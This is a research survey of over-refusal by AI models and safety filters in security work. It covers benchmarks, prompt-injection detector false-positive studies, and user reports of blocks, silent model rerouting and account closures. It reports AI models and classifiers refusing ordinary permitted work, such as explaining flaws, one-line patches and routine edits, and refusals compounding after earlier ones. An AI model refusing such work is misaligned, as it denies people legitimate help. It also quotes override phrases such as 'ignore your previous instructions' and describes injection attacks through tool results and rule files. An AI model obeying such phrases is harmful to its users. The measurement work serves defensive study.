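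The zero for computer security is weak evidence that a classifier would rarely block security professionals. An exam question contains no code to attack and no server to scan, and a one-letter answer gives an attacker nothing to use. Anthropic's cybersecurity rules mostly concern actions, so a classifier that learned them could block every penetration tester and still let all fifteen exam questions through. The sample is also small. A classifier that blocked 18% of such questions would have about a one-in-twenty chance of blocking none of the fifteen.

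Real questions from working people are a better test. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, built 3R-Bench from 150 posts on Security StackExchange, a public question-and-answer forum. Three security experts classified posts by risk and kept only those on which all three agreed, leaving 50 benign, 50 ambiguous and 50 high-risk requests. The researchers sent these to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, three versions of GPT-5.6 and three Chinese models. They recorded each response as one of four outcomes: full help, partial help that leaves out the operational details, a refusal by the model, or a block by the provider.

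Benign questions got full help almost every time. In a set of 25 that the researchers reused for a later experiment, the eight models gave 199 full answers out of a possible 200. The ambiguous questions, where the asker's permission was unclear or the technique was dual use, had more mixed results:

| Model | Full help | Partial help | Refused | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
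| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 21 | 0 | 4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 33 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| All eight models, out of 400 | 301 | 76 | 9 | 14 |

Yang and colleagues found that outright refusals were rare, at 2%. GPT-5.6 Terra refused none of the questions but gave full help with only half of them, so counting only refusals would have overstated how helpful it was. A security professional who needs a working command may not consider general advice an answer.

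These results probably understate how often models wrongly refuse requests in everyday use. The experts dropped every post they disagreed about, and disputed requests are the most likely to be wrongly refused. They also put some honest-looking requests in the high-risk group. One person asked whether a password-guessing tool could make its login attempts appear to come from many addresses, to test the login limit on their own website. The experts thought a model should refuse. If that person was telling the truth, a refusal would be a false positive, but it doesn't count as one in 3R-Bench. The models also had only a question to answer, with no tools or files to work on.

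### Work on programs and servers often doesn't

Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) tested agents that look for weaknesses in websites. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, they argue that an agent should identify its target before deciding whether to refuse. Under their proposal, it would always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems, and always agree to attack practice servers. For other targets, the decision would depend on the circumstances.

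One experiment used twenty simple web pages, each with a deliberate flaw, on the researchers' own machine. The researchers made a real website's address lead to these pages on it, which testers can do by editing a small file that tells a computer where to find each address. This is harmless because the traffic never leaves the machine. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused every task in all five rounds, while Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85% and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13%. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 explained that the address belonged to a real website and cited an American law against hacking.

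A quick look at the pages would have shown that they were fake. The agents refused this harmless job far more often than a dangerous one, in which the researchers placed flawed pages within real websites from the four forbidden sectors. Six of the eight models refused that job no more than 5% of the time. The two experiments differed in more than the target, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, an agent examined the target first and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs on the real websites.

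Jones and colleagues also combined ability and willingness into a single score for how useful an agent is to a security team:

usefulness = share of tasks solved × share of tasks not refused

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 13%, mostly because of refusals. The researchers attributed Gemini's score to a general tendency not to refuse rather than to better judgement about targets.

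The newest test is also the most discouraging for defenders. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, November 2026) gave ten models 430 vulnerable programs, most with publicly documented flaws, and made three separate requests about each. The first asked the model to find a flaw in the source code and explain it. The second asked for a proof of concept, which is a minimal demonstration that a known flaw is real. The third asked for a working exploit.

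Proofs of concept vary a lot in how much they help an attacker. Some only crash a program, but for some flaws even the simplest demonstration is a working attack. Three security experts therefore rated each proof of concept from 1 (a crash or something similar) to 4 (a working attack, or one that needs only trivial changes). Saebo and colleagues counted explanations as safe, along with proofs of concept rated 1 or 2. By this rule, 587 of the 1,290 requests were safe and the other 703 were risky.

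Five of the seven commercial models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run), refused nothing. The last column of the table below can be calculated from the researchers' figures because the table's three commercial models refused every proof of concept.

| Model | Safe requests refused or blocked | Requests to find and explain a flaw refused or blocked |
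|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 49% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 0% |

The two columns differ sharply for GPT-6 Astra, which explained flaws in 425 of 430 programs but built no proofs of concept. A simple rule against proofs of concept would produce almost the same result. If OpenAI intends to block all of them, its filter made five mistakes, all of them missing explanations. A developer who needs a crashing file to confirm that a patch works would also count many of the missing proofs of concept as mistakes.

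Opus 5.5 does poorly wherever the boundary is drawn. It declined 49% of the requests to find and explain a flaw in readable source code, one of the most ordinary jobs in software security. This is surprising because Anthropic says it leaves source-code scanning open to everyone on the earlier Opus 5. The requests may have seemed more suspicious because they included no explanation of who was asking or why. Saebo and colleagues also ran each test only once, but with 430 programs, chance is unlikely to account for much of the refusal rate.

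Filters outside the models caused 5,586 of the 5,614 refusals by the commercial models, either by blocking the request or by switching to a weaker model. Almost every stop on Opus 5.5 was a switch to Opus 5. The researchers ended the run at the switch and counted it as a refusal, though a real user might still have received a useful answer from Opus 5. Wintermute (2026) reports a similar pattern in biology, where 16 combinations of model and software refused between 7% and 74% of routine research tasks, most often because of provider filters.

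The filters were poor at telling safer proofs of concept from riskier ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the safer ones (93%) than the riskier ones (76%). GPT-5.6 Terra refused only slightly more of the riskier ones (13%) than the safer ones (4%). Human experts find the distinction difficult too. When Saebo and colleagues compared the ratings in pairs, the experts disagreed about one time in six on whether a proof of concept counted as safe.

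Filters also stopped the models at different points. GPT-6 Astra's filter acted immediately in 863 of 865 cases. Opus 4.8 processed almost 250,000 tokens on average before a filter stopped it, so an agent could be far into a task when its user lost access to the model.

### Explaining yourself can make it worse

Campbell and colleagues found that statements of permission, the obvious explanation for a security professional to add when a request fails, were associated with more refusals. The models refused 21.8% of the students' prompts that contained phrases such as "blue team" (the defending side) or "authorized", and 11.6% of the others. They refused 50% of prompts that contained both a statement of permission and an attack word.

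The study's averages imply that the 50% figure comes from only about ten prompts, of which the models refused five. The comparison between 21.8% and 11.6% is more reliable, but people are more likely to mention permission when they know that a request sounds bad, which could explain some of the difference. To test whether the statement of permission itself mattered, the researchers had a model rewrite prompts without it, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But they describe rewriting the prompts that the models had refused. If only those prompts got a second attempt, the rate could not have risen, however they were reworded. Sending a prompt again unchanged can sometimes be enough to get a different response. When Jordan sent Opus 5 the harmless prompts it had refused once four more times, it gave mixed responses to about 10% of them.

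In a cleaner experiment, Saebo and colleagues took 50 of their programs and put one of four introductions before the same requests. The introductions described the user as a student with a lab assignment, an engineer testing their own company's software, a penetration tester with written authorisation from a client, or a researcher running a benchmark. They had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 4.8 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each introduction made Opus 5.5 less helpful. It accepted 39 of 73 safe requests without an introduction, and between 27 and 37 with one. GPT-5.6 Terra instead became more willing to help with risky requests. It refused 42 of 77 without an introduction, and between 16 and 39 with one.

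So the effect that Campbell and colleagues reported occurs in at least one current model, but it doesn't hold generally. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* gives an opposite example, in which three leading models refused one prompt but accepted another that asked for the same actions with a different stated purpose. A penetration tester can't predict from these results whether mentioning the contract will help.

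Earlier turns in a conversation also affect whether a model refuses. Yang and colleagues placed an invented exchange before each of their ambiguous questions, in which the assistant refused the same question twice. Full answers fell from 301 out of 400 to 231. When the assistant agreed in the invented exchange instead, full answers rose to 324. The fake refusals had much less effect on clearly benign questions, which got full answers 397 times out of 400. For borderline work, one mistaken refusal may therefore make another more likely.

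In another experiment, the researchers split 75 tasks into steps a professional might take, asking for an explanation, a feasibility assessment, a small proof of concept, and then another version. Full answers fell from 445 out of 600 to 343. Some of that decline may reflect good judgement, since a third of the tasks were high-risk and the conversation made their direction clearer. But full answers to benign tasks also fell, from 199 out of 200 to 180. Two of the GPT-5.6 models gave more full answers than before, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 67 out of 75 to 20. The students in the competition study asked only single questions, so its 12.2% figure doesn't include any refusals of this kind.

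## How often do injection detectors flag harmless technical text?

Injection detectors look for planted instructions rather than for malicious users, so they can flag a manual or a log file that someone only wanted a model to read. Published false positive rates range from zero to 100%, depending on the detector and the kind of text.

### How a detector learns suspicious words

Developers build a detector by training a model on attacks and ordinary texts, each labelled as one or the other. The model can use any difference between the two groups to predict the labels, even one unrelated to malice. Many known attacks contain a phrase like "ignore your previous instructions", and ordinary chatbot requests rarely do, so a model that reacts to "ignore" and "instructions" will get many of the labels right.

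In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained one detector that is simple enough to inspect. It multiplies the frequency of each word by a learned weight and adds up the results, much as Anthropic's linear probe does with activations. The largest weights belonged to common words such as "the" and "you", but more telling words also had high weights, including "tool" (5.9), "disregard" (5.2), "system" (5.1) and "instructions" (4.5). The detector gave a score of 0.72 to a request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky, and 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists attacks. With a threshold near 0.5, it would have blocked both.

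Technical writing is full of these words, as some invented examples show:

| Kind of text | Harmless example |
|---|---|
| Manual | Ignore this warning if you are upgrading from version 3. |
| Source comment | Override the system default here. |
| Log | System: administrator override accepted, previous session closed. |
| Shell command | sudo tail /var/log/system.log |
| Security report | The email told the assistant to disregard its instructions and forward the inbox. |

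The shell command only displays the end of a log file, but it uses "sudo", which runs commands with administrator rights and is common in attacks. The security report is harder to classify because it describes a real attack in the attacker's own words.

Most detectors are models that process whole sentences, so they could in principle distinguish a quotation from a command, but they often fail to. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) tested ProtectAI v2, a popular open detector, on a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in some code. The detector labelled the question an injection, and most of its attention (a measure of how much each word influences the model's processing) went to the word "ignore".

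### The NotInject test

Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject to measure this trigger-word bias. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary requests, then picked those that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and then three people with security expertise removed words that had no real connection with attacks, leaving 113 words. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences around these words, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The set has 339 sentences, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words.

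A good detector should let every sentence through. The table shows how many each detector let through, and the share of real attacks it caught in separate tests.

| Detector | One trigger word | Three trigger words | All 339 sentences | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 3% | 0% | 0.9% | 97% |
| Deepset | 5% | 4% | 5.3% | 92% |
| Fmops | 5% | 6% | 5.6% | 94% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 76% | 46% | 56.6% | 49% |
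| Llama-2-chat | 82% | 67% | 76.4% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 79% | 86.7% | 79% |
| InjecGuard | 91% | 81% | 87.3% | 77% |
| Lakera Guard | 90% | 80% | 87.6% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 99% | 99.7% | 28% |

Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged 336 of the 339 harmless sentences. Llama Guard 3 flagged one, but it is a general safety filter and missed nearly three-quarters of the attacks.

Several detectors did worse as the number of trigger words rose. But programming and computer systems are the subject of 16 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word and 41 of the 113 with three, so ProtectAI v2 may have been reacting partly to the technical subject matter. Li and Liu don't report accuracy by topic, so their results don't show how much each factor contributed.

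Li and Liu propose their own detector, InjecGuard (now called PIGuard), as a remedy. After training it once, they fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences from random combinations of the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences it let through rose from 64% to 87%, and it also caught slightly more attacks. With 2,000 extra sentences, the share let through rose to 93%, but the share of attacks caught fell from 77% to 71%.

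The test is biased towards this remedy because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test sentences and the extra training sentences, building each around one to three suspicious words. InjecGuard could therefore have learned to recognise that style of sentence without getting much better at classifying harmless text in general.

### Newer detectors and security topics

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the trigger words cause the false alarms. They ran five detectors on 113 harmless prompts with three trigger words each, then removed the words and ran the detectors again.

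| Detector | Flagged with trigger words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Fmops | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that surface patterns cause the rejections. The figures support this for Prompt Guard 2 and ProtectAI v2, where removing the words eliminated more than half of the false alarms. The other three detectors still flagged most of the same prompts, so something else in the text must have triggered them.

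Such scores can also go out of date quickly. Li and Liu found that Lakera Guard, a commercial service, flagged about 20% of the three-word sentences in 2024, against 58.5% here. Lakera may have changed the service, or the two teams may have used different settings.

Prompt Guard 2 is a big improvement on its predecessor. Newer general safety filters also do well on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard flagged no more than 4% of the sentences, however many trigger words they contained, and that Granite flagged 10.6% of those with three. But a general safety filter can let harmless sentences through and still miss most injections, as Llama Guard 3 did.

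Only about a quarter of NotInject's sentences are technical, so it is of limited use for judging how detectors affect security professionals. Shire and Kim assembled 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and related subjects. They took 872 from public collections, including real chatbot conversations, and wrote the other 600 to be as difficult as possible. A second person independently labeled 200 of the prompts and agreed with the first on all but one.

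| Detector | Flagged, public prompts | Flagged, prompts written for the test |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-PI | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Shire and Kim's most accurate detector | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 (small version) | 23.7% | 9.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 8.3% | 41.0% |

The researchers' own detector wrongly flagged 31.4% of the public security prompts but only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. The ordinary prompts resembled its training data, so the gap would probably be smaller in practice. Some of the public prompts also have little to do with security work. The detector flagged 59% of the public prompts with phrases such as "act as a" or "imagine you are", and 25% of the rest. Requests for a chatbot to play a character may therefore account for a good part of the 31.4%.

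Prompt Guard 2 has a fairly low rate here, but it also caught only 37% of the attacks in the same benchmark.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. In one training run, Shire and Kim's detector gave about a third of the harmless security prompts a score of at least 0.9, the same range as real attacks. Across all the thresholds at which the detector still performed well on the main test, the lowest false positive rate on the public prompts was about 23%.

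They also tried a remedy similar to Li and Liu's, adding 419 harmless security prompts to the training data. The false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts written for the test, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts, which resembled the added examples much less. A company that writes its own training examples and then tests on similar ones could easily believe it had fixed the problem.

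### When a detector screens everything an agent reads

An agent may read dozens of files, web pages and command results during a task. If a detector screens each of them, one false alarm can stop the work. Liu (2026) measured this in *Passing the Test You Trained On* for fifteen detectors on two sets of simulated tasks. *AgentDojo* (2024) covers office work, banking, travel and workplace chat, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline.

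Both sets come with the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, such as looking up an account and then making a payment. Liu ran these calls without an AI model or any attack, recorded the results and passed them to the detectors, so every alarm was a mistake. Liu used each detector's default threshold and counted a task as stopped if the detector flagged any of the task's tool results.

The last column of the table shows the share of attacks that each detector caught in a separate test on AgentDojo when Liu set the detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless results.

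| Detector | Harmless results flagged, AgentDojo | Tasks stopped, AgentDojo | Tasks stopped, τ-bench | Attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS (2023) | 78.5% | 97.9% | 99.6% | 23.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 30.1% | 69.1% | 80.3% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 29.5% | 59.8% | 20.9% | 2.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (2025) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Prismor (2026) | 6.5% | 17.5% | 67.7% | 72.2% |
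| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 82.2% |

ProtectAI v2's 30% false positive rate led to a 69% loss of tasks in AgentDojo, because an average task produced three or four tool results and each could be wrongly flagged.

Trigger words can't explain all of these alarms. When a banking tool returned a message saying "Password updated.", PIGuard gave it a score of 1.00, the highest possible. The message contains no instruction, but it arrives in the labelled format that programs use to exchange data. When Liu removed such labels from another set of AgentDojo results, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before.

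According to Liu, detectors work on text whose form resembles their training data. Horizon-Labs trained its detector on documents and tool results containing planted attacks, and that detector did best on both sets of tasks. Prompt Guard 2 also stopped almost no tasks, so false alarms from these two detectors needn't disrupt an agent much. But newer detectors aren't necessarily better. Prismor came out in 2026 and would have stopped two-thirds of the τ-bench tasks.

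The tasks-stopped figures are based on the assumption that a flag always stops the task, because the system either discards the result or halts to ask a person. That overstates the loss for products that only attach a warning, as Anthropic's programming assistant does in auto mode. The test also used simulated data, which is tidier than real web pages and program output. The effect of labels on PIGuard suggests that the rates could be quite different on real data.

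*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports results from agents that ran the AgentDojo tasks while under attack. In one comparison, an agent with an injection detector completed 32% of its tasks, while an agent whose defence was to repeat the user's request completed 70%. The detector also did worse in three other comparisons, by 12 to 21 percentage points. False alarms explain only part of this gap. When a detector correctly flags a bill with an attack hidden in it, the agent may also lose the amount and account number it needs to pay the bill.

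### Instructions that developers write for agents

AgentDojo and τ-bench contain no programming tasks. Coding agents pose an additional difficulty for detectors because developers write rule files that tell an agent how to work on a project, such as which tests to run before it changes anything. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* tested five detectors on such files.

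PromptArmor, one of the detectors, flagged many harmless files because, according to the 2026 paper, rule files consist of instructions to the agent. PromptArmor correctly detected text meant to direct a model, but the files were harmless because the developer wanted them there, which the wording alone can't show.

Scanners also flag harmless skill files, which teach an agent how to do a particular job. *SkillGate* (2026) compared scanners that look for malicious skill files, a broader task than detecting injections. On 1,500 harmless files, ClawVet raised 756 false alarms and SkillScanner raised 261, because both match security vocabulary in ordinary documentation. SkillGate, the tool the paper proposes, raised 17. A version of SkillScanner that adds a language model raised 11 at its best threshold, so a further check by a model that considers context seems to remove most of these false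 alarms.

### Do technical users get more false alarms?

These studies compare kinds of text, not groups of users, and their results only partly support the idea that technical users are worse off.

The clearest evidence comes from README files, the introductory manuals in software projects. Liu ran the detectors on about 2,500 passages each from README files, business emails and educational web pages. ProtectAI v2 flagged 9.8% of the README passages, 1.2% of the emails and 0.5% of the web pages. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of the README passages, and its overall average implies that it flagged only about 2% of the emails and web pages. Two older detectors, from Deepset and Fmops, flagged every README passage. Formatting caused much of the problem. When Liu removed the markup, such as the code for tables and links, PIGuard's rate on README passages fell to 5.6%.

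*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that a combination of several defences wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts. Most of these contained instruction-like language, such as technical documentation about system commands.

There is less evidence on commercial products. In *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market*, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes tests it finished before 10 March 2025. The team sent 1,000 harmless prompts to three cloud platforms, with every filter at its strictest setting.

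| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked on input | Of these, code reviews | Malicious prompts blocked on input, out of 123 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 65 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 112 |
| 3 | 131 | 25 | 114 |

Every harmless prompt that the input filters blocked on the first two platforms was a request to review code. On the third, 95 of the 131 were mathematics questions. Unit 42 doesn't say how many of the 1,000 prompts were code reviews, so a false positive rate for code can't be calculated. The injection and content filters also ran together, and the platforms are anonymous, so the results don't give a rate for Microsoft's Prompt Shields or any other named detector.

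Shire and Kim's results point the other way for ordinary code. Their word-counting detector flagged 0.4% of harmless code samples and 25.2% of harmless legal texts. It still caught 92% of the attacks written in programming vocabulary, so it wasn't letting everything about code through.

How often technical users' text is flagged therefore probably depends more on the detector and the task than on the users being technical. Prompt Guard 2 flagged at most 0.3% of Liu's READMEs, emails and web pages combined, but 10.2% of Shire and Kim's public prompts about security and related subjects. A programmer who uses it to screen ordinary documentation should rarely see false positives, while someone who writes system prompts or studies attacks on them could see many.

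All of these rates may understate how often detectors interrupt people who work with real injections. A chatbot developer's test file contains real attacks, so these benchmarks would count a flag on it as a correct detection, even though the flag stops legitimate work.

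## What happens to people's work when a filter stops it?

A block counts as one failed request in a benchmark, but at work it can also end a conversation, waste hours of an agent's effort or lead to someone losing their account. The evidence comes mostly from forum posts, bug reports and blogs from 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI added new cybersecurity filters to their programming tools.

### Ordinary tasks that get no answer

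In April 2026, soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, users complained on the forum of Cursor, a code editor that sends their requests to models from several companies. One user's post, *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), lists simple requests that produced an error about Anthropic's usage policy, such as changing a setting from true to false and writing "Hello, world!" The post names both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 as the model, so it isn't clear which one was running. In *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, another customer, who had spent weeks on an internal software project with Opus 4.6, describes getting the error for every action on 4.7.

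Some of these reports contain almost nothing an outsider could check. In *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, the only step given for reproducing the problem is "use opus 4.7". Cursor's reply was more useful, telling the user that the error came from Anthropic, that Opus 4.7 had noticeably stricter filters than 4.6, and that Cursor was seeing many false positives on legitimate code.

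SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* (2026) summarises The Register's review of complaints about Claude Code on GitHub. Users filed more than 30 reports in April about usage-policy errors on seemingly harmless content, including Russian-language prompts and material for a cybersecurity lab. Some already had an exemption from Anthropic, but the filter failed to recognise it when they used the API.

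Helton, whose question about git hooks had triggered a block that same month, did get the exemption. Anthropic approved the application for dual-use security work within a few days, which is quick for a background check but a long wait for someone who only wanted to review some new settings.

People were still running into such blocks in November. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to their own product. Claude Code found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, but when the engineer told it to go ahead, a safeguard blocked the fix. Anthropic allows people to find and patch flaws in their own code, so going by the engineer's account, the block was a mistake under the company's own rules.

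Anthropic again offers an exemption. The engineer, techtipsy, objected to waiting several business days, handing over a passport or identity card, and giving up any special limits on how long Anthropic keeps customer data. Techtipsy finished the repair with another company's model, but also wants to adapt public attack code to test whether it works against the product. Anthropic warns that its filters may interrupt such tests, so blocking them would be less clearly a mistake.

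Sometimes the model, rather than a filter, seems to stop the work. In *Claude Code Opus 4.7 keeps checking on malware*, a customer who pays $200 a month says that Claude Code refused to work on a program for reading web pages, treating the work as an attempt to bypass security measures. It also began each task with a line such as "Own bug file — not malware." The model had apparently learned to check for malware first, and an exemption from the classifiers might not change that.

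### One block can end the whole session

Claude Code resends the earlier conversation to the model with every new message, so whatever set off the filter is still there when the user moves on to a different question.

On 6 April 2026, before Opus 4.7 came out, the news site PiunikaWeb reported that security researchers could no longer continue work that had gone through days earlier. One of them, Tim Becker, got the same error each time he tried to resume several exploit-development sessions. Anthropic regards exploit writing as high-risk, so it may well have meant to stop those sessions, but even simple, harmless follow-up messages could fail, and people had to start over. Anthropic had warned on its help page that the new protections might flag some legitimate defensive work and vulnerability research.

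Mike Loukides, who writes a monthly round-up of technology trends for O'Reilly Radar, lost a session even though he wasn't doing security work. He had Claude read about a dozen news sites every day and pick out the important articles, following instructions in a skill file. The file had worked for a couple of months before Claude Sonnet 5's filters blocked it. When Loukides asked why, Claude pointed to an inaccurate description it had written of one site, Hacker News, which contained the words "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting".

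Loukides changed the wording, but every prompt in the original session still returned the same error, including a request to save the corrected file to GitHub. The skill worked in a new session.

The description may not have been the cause. The filter is separate from Claude, so any explanation from Claude was a guess. Loukides had both changed the wording and started a new session before the skill worked again, and either could have fixed the problem. The smaller Claude Haiku ran the skill without a problem, and GPT-5.6 ran a very similar one.

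Security terms can also build up during routine technical work. yurukusa (2026), in *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?*, collects GitHub reports from people who install software on circuit boards, audit servers or make their own programs harder to attack. In one case, the agent displayed a 17,000-line blocklist, and that alone apparently triggered the filter. yurukusa argues that each security term makes the conversation look more suspicious, until "continue" or "flash board 3" (an instruction to load software onto a circuit board) triggers the filter.

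That can't explain a wave of blocks later in June. *Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"* (yurukusa, 2026) describes users who were blocked while making ordinary edits to database programs, and some who had only typed "hi". The blocks appeared in a narrow range of Claude Code versions. A software fault seems more likely than a strict rule, and users couldn't have avoided the blocks by choosing their words more carefully.

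An attacker can divide a break-in into steps that each look harmless, and a filter that checked only the latest message would miss the pattern. Loukides accepts that this is a good reason to check the whole conversation, but questions whether an innocent project should lose all the context the model has accumulated about it when a filter stops it.

The error that Helton received includes a link to the exemption form and advice to edit the last message or start a new session, then switch to another model if the refusals continue. Editing helps only if the last message caused the block, and the cause may be a file that the agent read an hour earlier. In *Request blocked by Anthropic*, Cursor tells a customer that Anthropic's filter checks the project's code as well as the chat, so the same file could trigger the filter again in a new session.

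### When a weaker model answers

On 12 February 2026, a programmer who had been using OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning noticed that the model had become much slower and felt different. The programmer turned on detailed logging in Codex and posted the log in *Ask HN* (2026). The log showed that the older GPT-5.2 had written the answer.

OpenAI sends requests to an older model when its checks detect possible cybersecurity risks, and at the time Codex did not notify users of the switch. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes what appears to be the company's notice. According to the notice, users had to verify their identity to regain access, and OpenAI would add warnings to the product.

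According to a comment on Hacker News, OpenAI had a bug that flagged people for cyber abuse by mistake. The commenter thought OpenAI had fixed it and that most of those affected didn't need to do anything. But the programmer who posted the log later reported the same rerouting again, after verifying their identity.

Few people would have noticed the switch without a log. Speed is a poor clue, because another user in the forum thread found GPT-5.3-Codex about three times slower than its predecessor on launch day and wondered whether the servers were overloaded. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) gives a short command that prints the name of the model that answered. Someone who doesn't run it could spend an afternoon rewriting prompts for a model they aren't using. Vaughan also explains that repeated flags can reroute a whole account.

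Fable 5 notified users when it switched to Opus 4.8, but security researchers still complained about the switches. OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* summarises a complaint from June that legitimate security research was blocked or answered by the older model. Anthropic replied that it was working to reduce false positives and planned to support legitimate defensive research. Complaints from that month reflect very little use, because Fable went offline only days after its launch.

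Anthropic had also restricted Fable's help with building advanced language models, and at first users could not see when the restriction applied. The company apologised, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic had hidden the restriction, according to a statement Willison quotes, because people can probe a safeguard they can see, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and cause few false positives. After Anthropic decided to show the restriction, the spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Developers may still be better off, because they know to try another model when they can see that a request was blocked.

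### Paid work that goes to waste

Anthropic introduced Opus 4.7 as a model for difficult coding jobs that had needed close supervision. A block does more damage in a long job because the agent may have done a lot of work before the filter stops it, as happened with Opus 4.8 in tests by Saebo and colleagues.

In *Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) Usage Policy Violations*, a Cursor customer describes asking Opus 4.7 to find and repair files that another model had saved in the wrong text format. Opus found more than 160 and labelled the repair critical. When Opus began the repair, the filter stopped it for violating Anthropic's usage policy. The customer still had the diagnosis, but if the block had come halfway through the repair, they would have had to work out which files Opus had already changed.

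yurukusa argues that users pay twice for such a block. They pay for the tokens that the blocked request consumed, and then for a new session in which the model has to read the same files again. yurukusa suggests asking Anthropic for a refund on those grounds. In *Getting request violated model provider acceptance policy*, Cursor tells a customer whose harmless request for a word list had failed that the request would not count towards their usage. That covers the failed request, but not the extra ones needed to get back to the same point. In *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, one user suspects that rephrasing pushes some customers beyond the credits in their plan, but offers no figures.

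OpenAI's filters can hide an entire answer. Vaughan (2026), in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, lists a GitHub report from 11 July 2026 about Codex repeatedly hiding authorised defensive work on a user's own code. Another report from that month calls the Codex app "operationally unusable" for defenders. If an agent has edited files before its answer disappears, the user has to inspect the files to find out what it did.

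The same month, an update to Codex caused a different problem. Codex can use a second AI agent, Guardian, to review what the first one is about to do. On 9 July, OpenAI released version 0.144.0 with new instructions for Guardian. According to Vaughan, Guardian began to treat ordinary uses of "git push" as data theft. Programmers use that command many times a week to upload their changes to a shared copy of a project. Stealing a company's code also involves sending it to another computer, but in these cases the destination was the user's own private storage. OpenAI restored the old instructions in version 0.144.2 on 13 July.

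The rollback is well documented, but the claim about git push is poorly supported. The release note that Vaughan quotes mentions only a "prompting regression", meaning that new instructions had made something worse. For the git push claim, Vaughan cites the notes for version 0.144.0, but OpenAI published those on the day of the update, so they could hardly have described complaints that came afterwards. Vaughan also says, without giving a source, that Guardian mistook publishing software packages for an attack and routine password changes for theft.

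### Warnings and closed accounts

On 21 June 2026, OpenAI deactivated the ChatGPT Pro account of someone who was building a commercial app. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive* (2026), this person says their team had used Codex to scan its own app and servers for vulnerabilities. OpenAI rejected the appeal. Another user, in *False Positive Account Deactivation*, reports losing an organisation's account after using Codex to write commands for moving a server. The user is guessing that the commands caused the deactivation. A reply explained that the forum generally doesn't deal with account problems.

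Some people receive a warning first, but they may not learn much from it. *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email* is by a developer who had recently built a web page editor and could think of nothing else that might have looked unusual. *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* is another developer's complaint that the warning didn't identify the prompt, the rule or what to avoid in future. This developer's normal work includes login systems, backups and administrative tools, any of which might set off the next warning.

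OpenAI may have a reason to be vague. If it told attackers which prompt exposed them, they could change it and try again. But an honest developer who doesn't know the cause can't do much about the problem. Naming the rule but not the prompt would help developers while telling attackers less.

Even if OpenAI is right that its checks affect little of its traffic, a closed account stops all of a person's work with the model, including work unrelated to security. Verification doesn't always restore access. One user whose GitHub report is on Vaughan's list wrote in its title that false positives had blocked their verification too.

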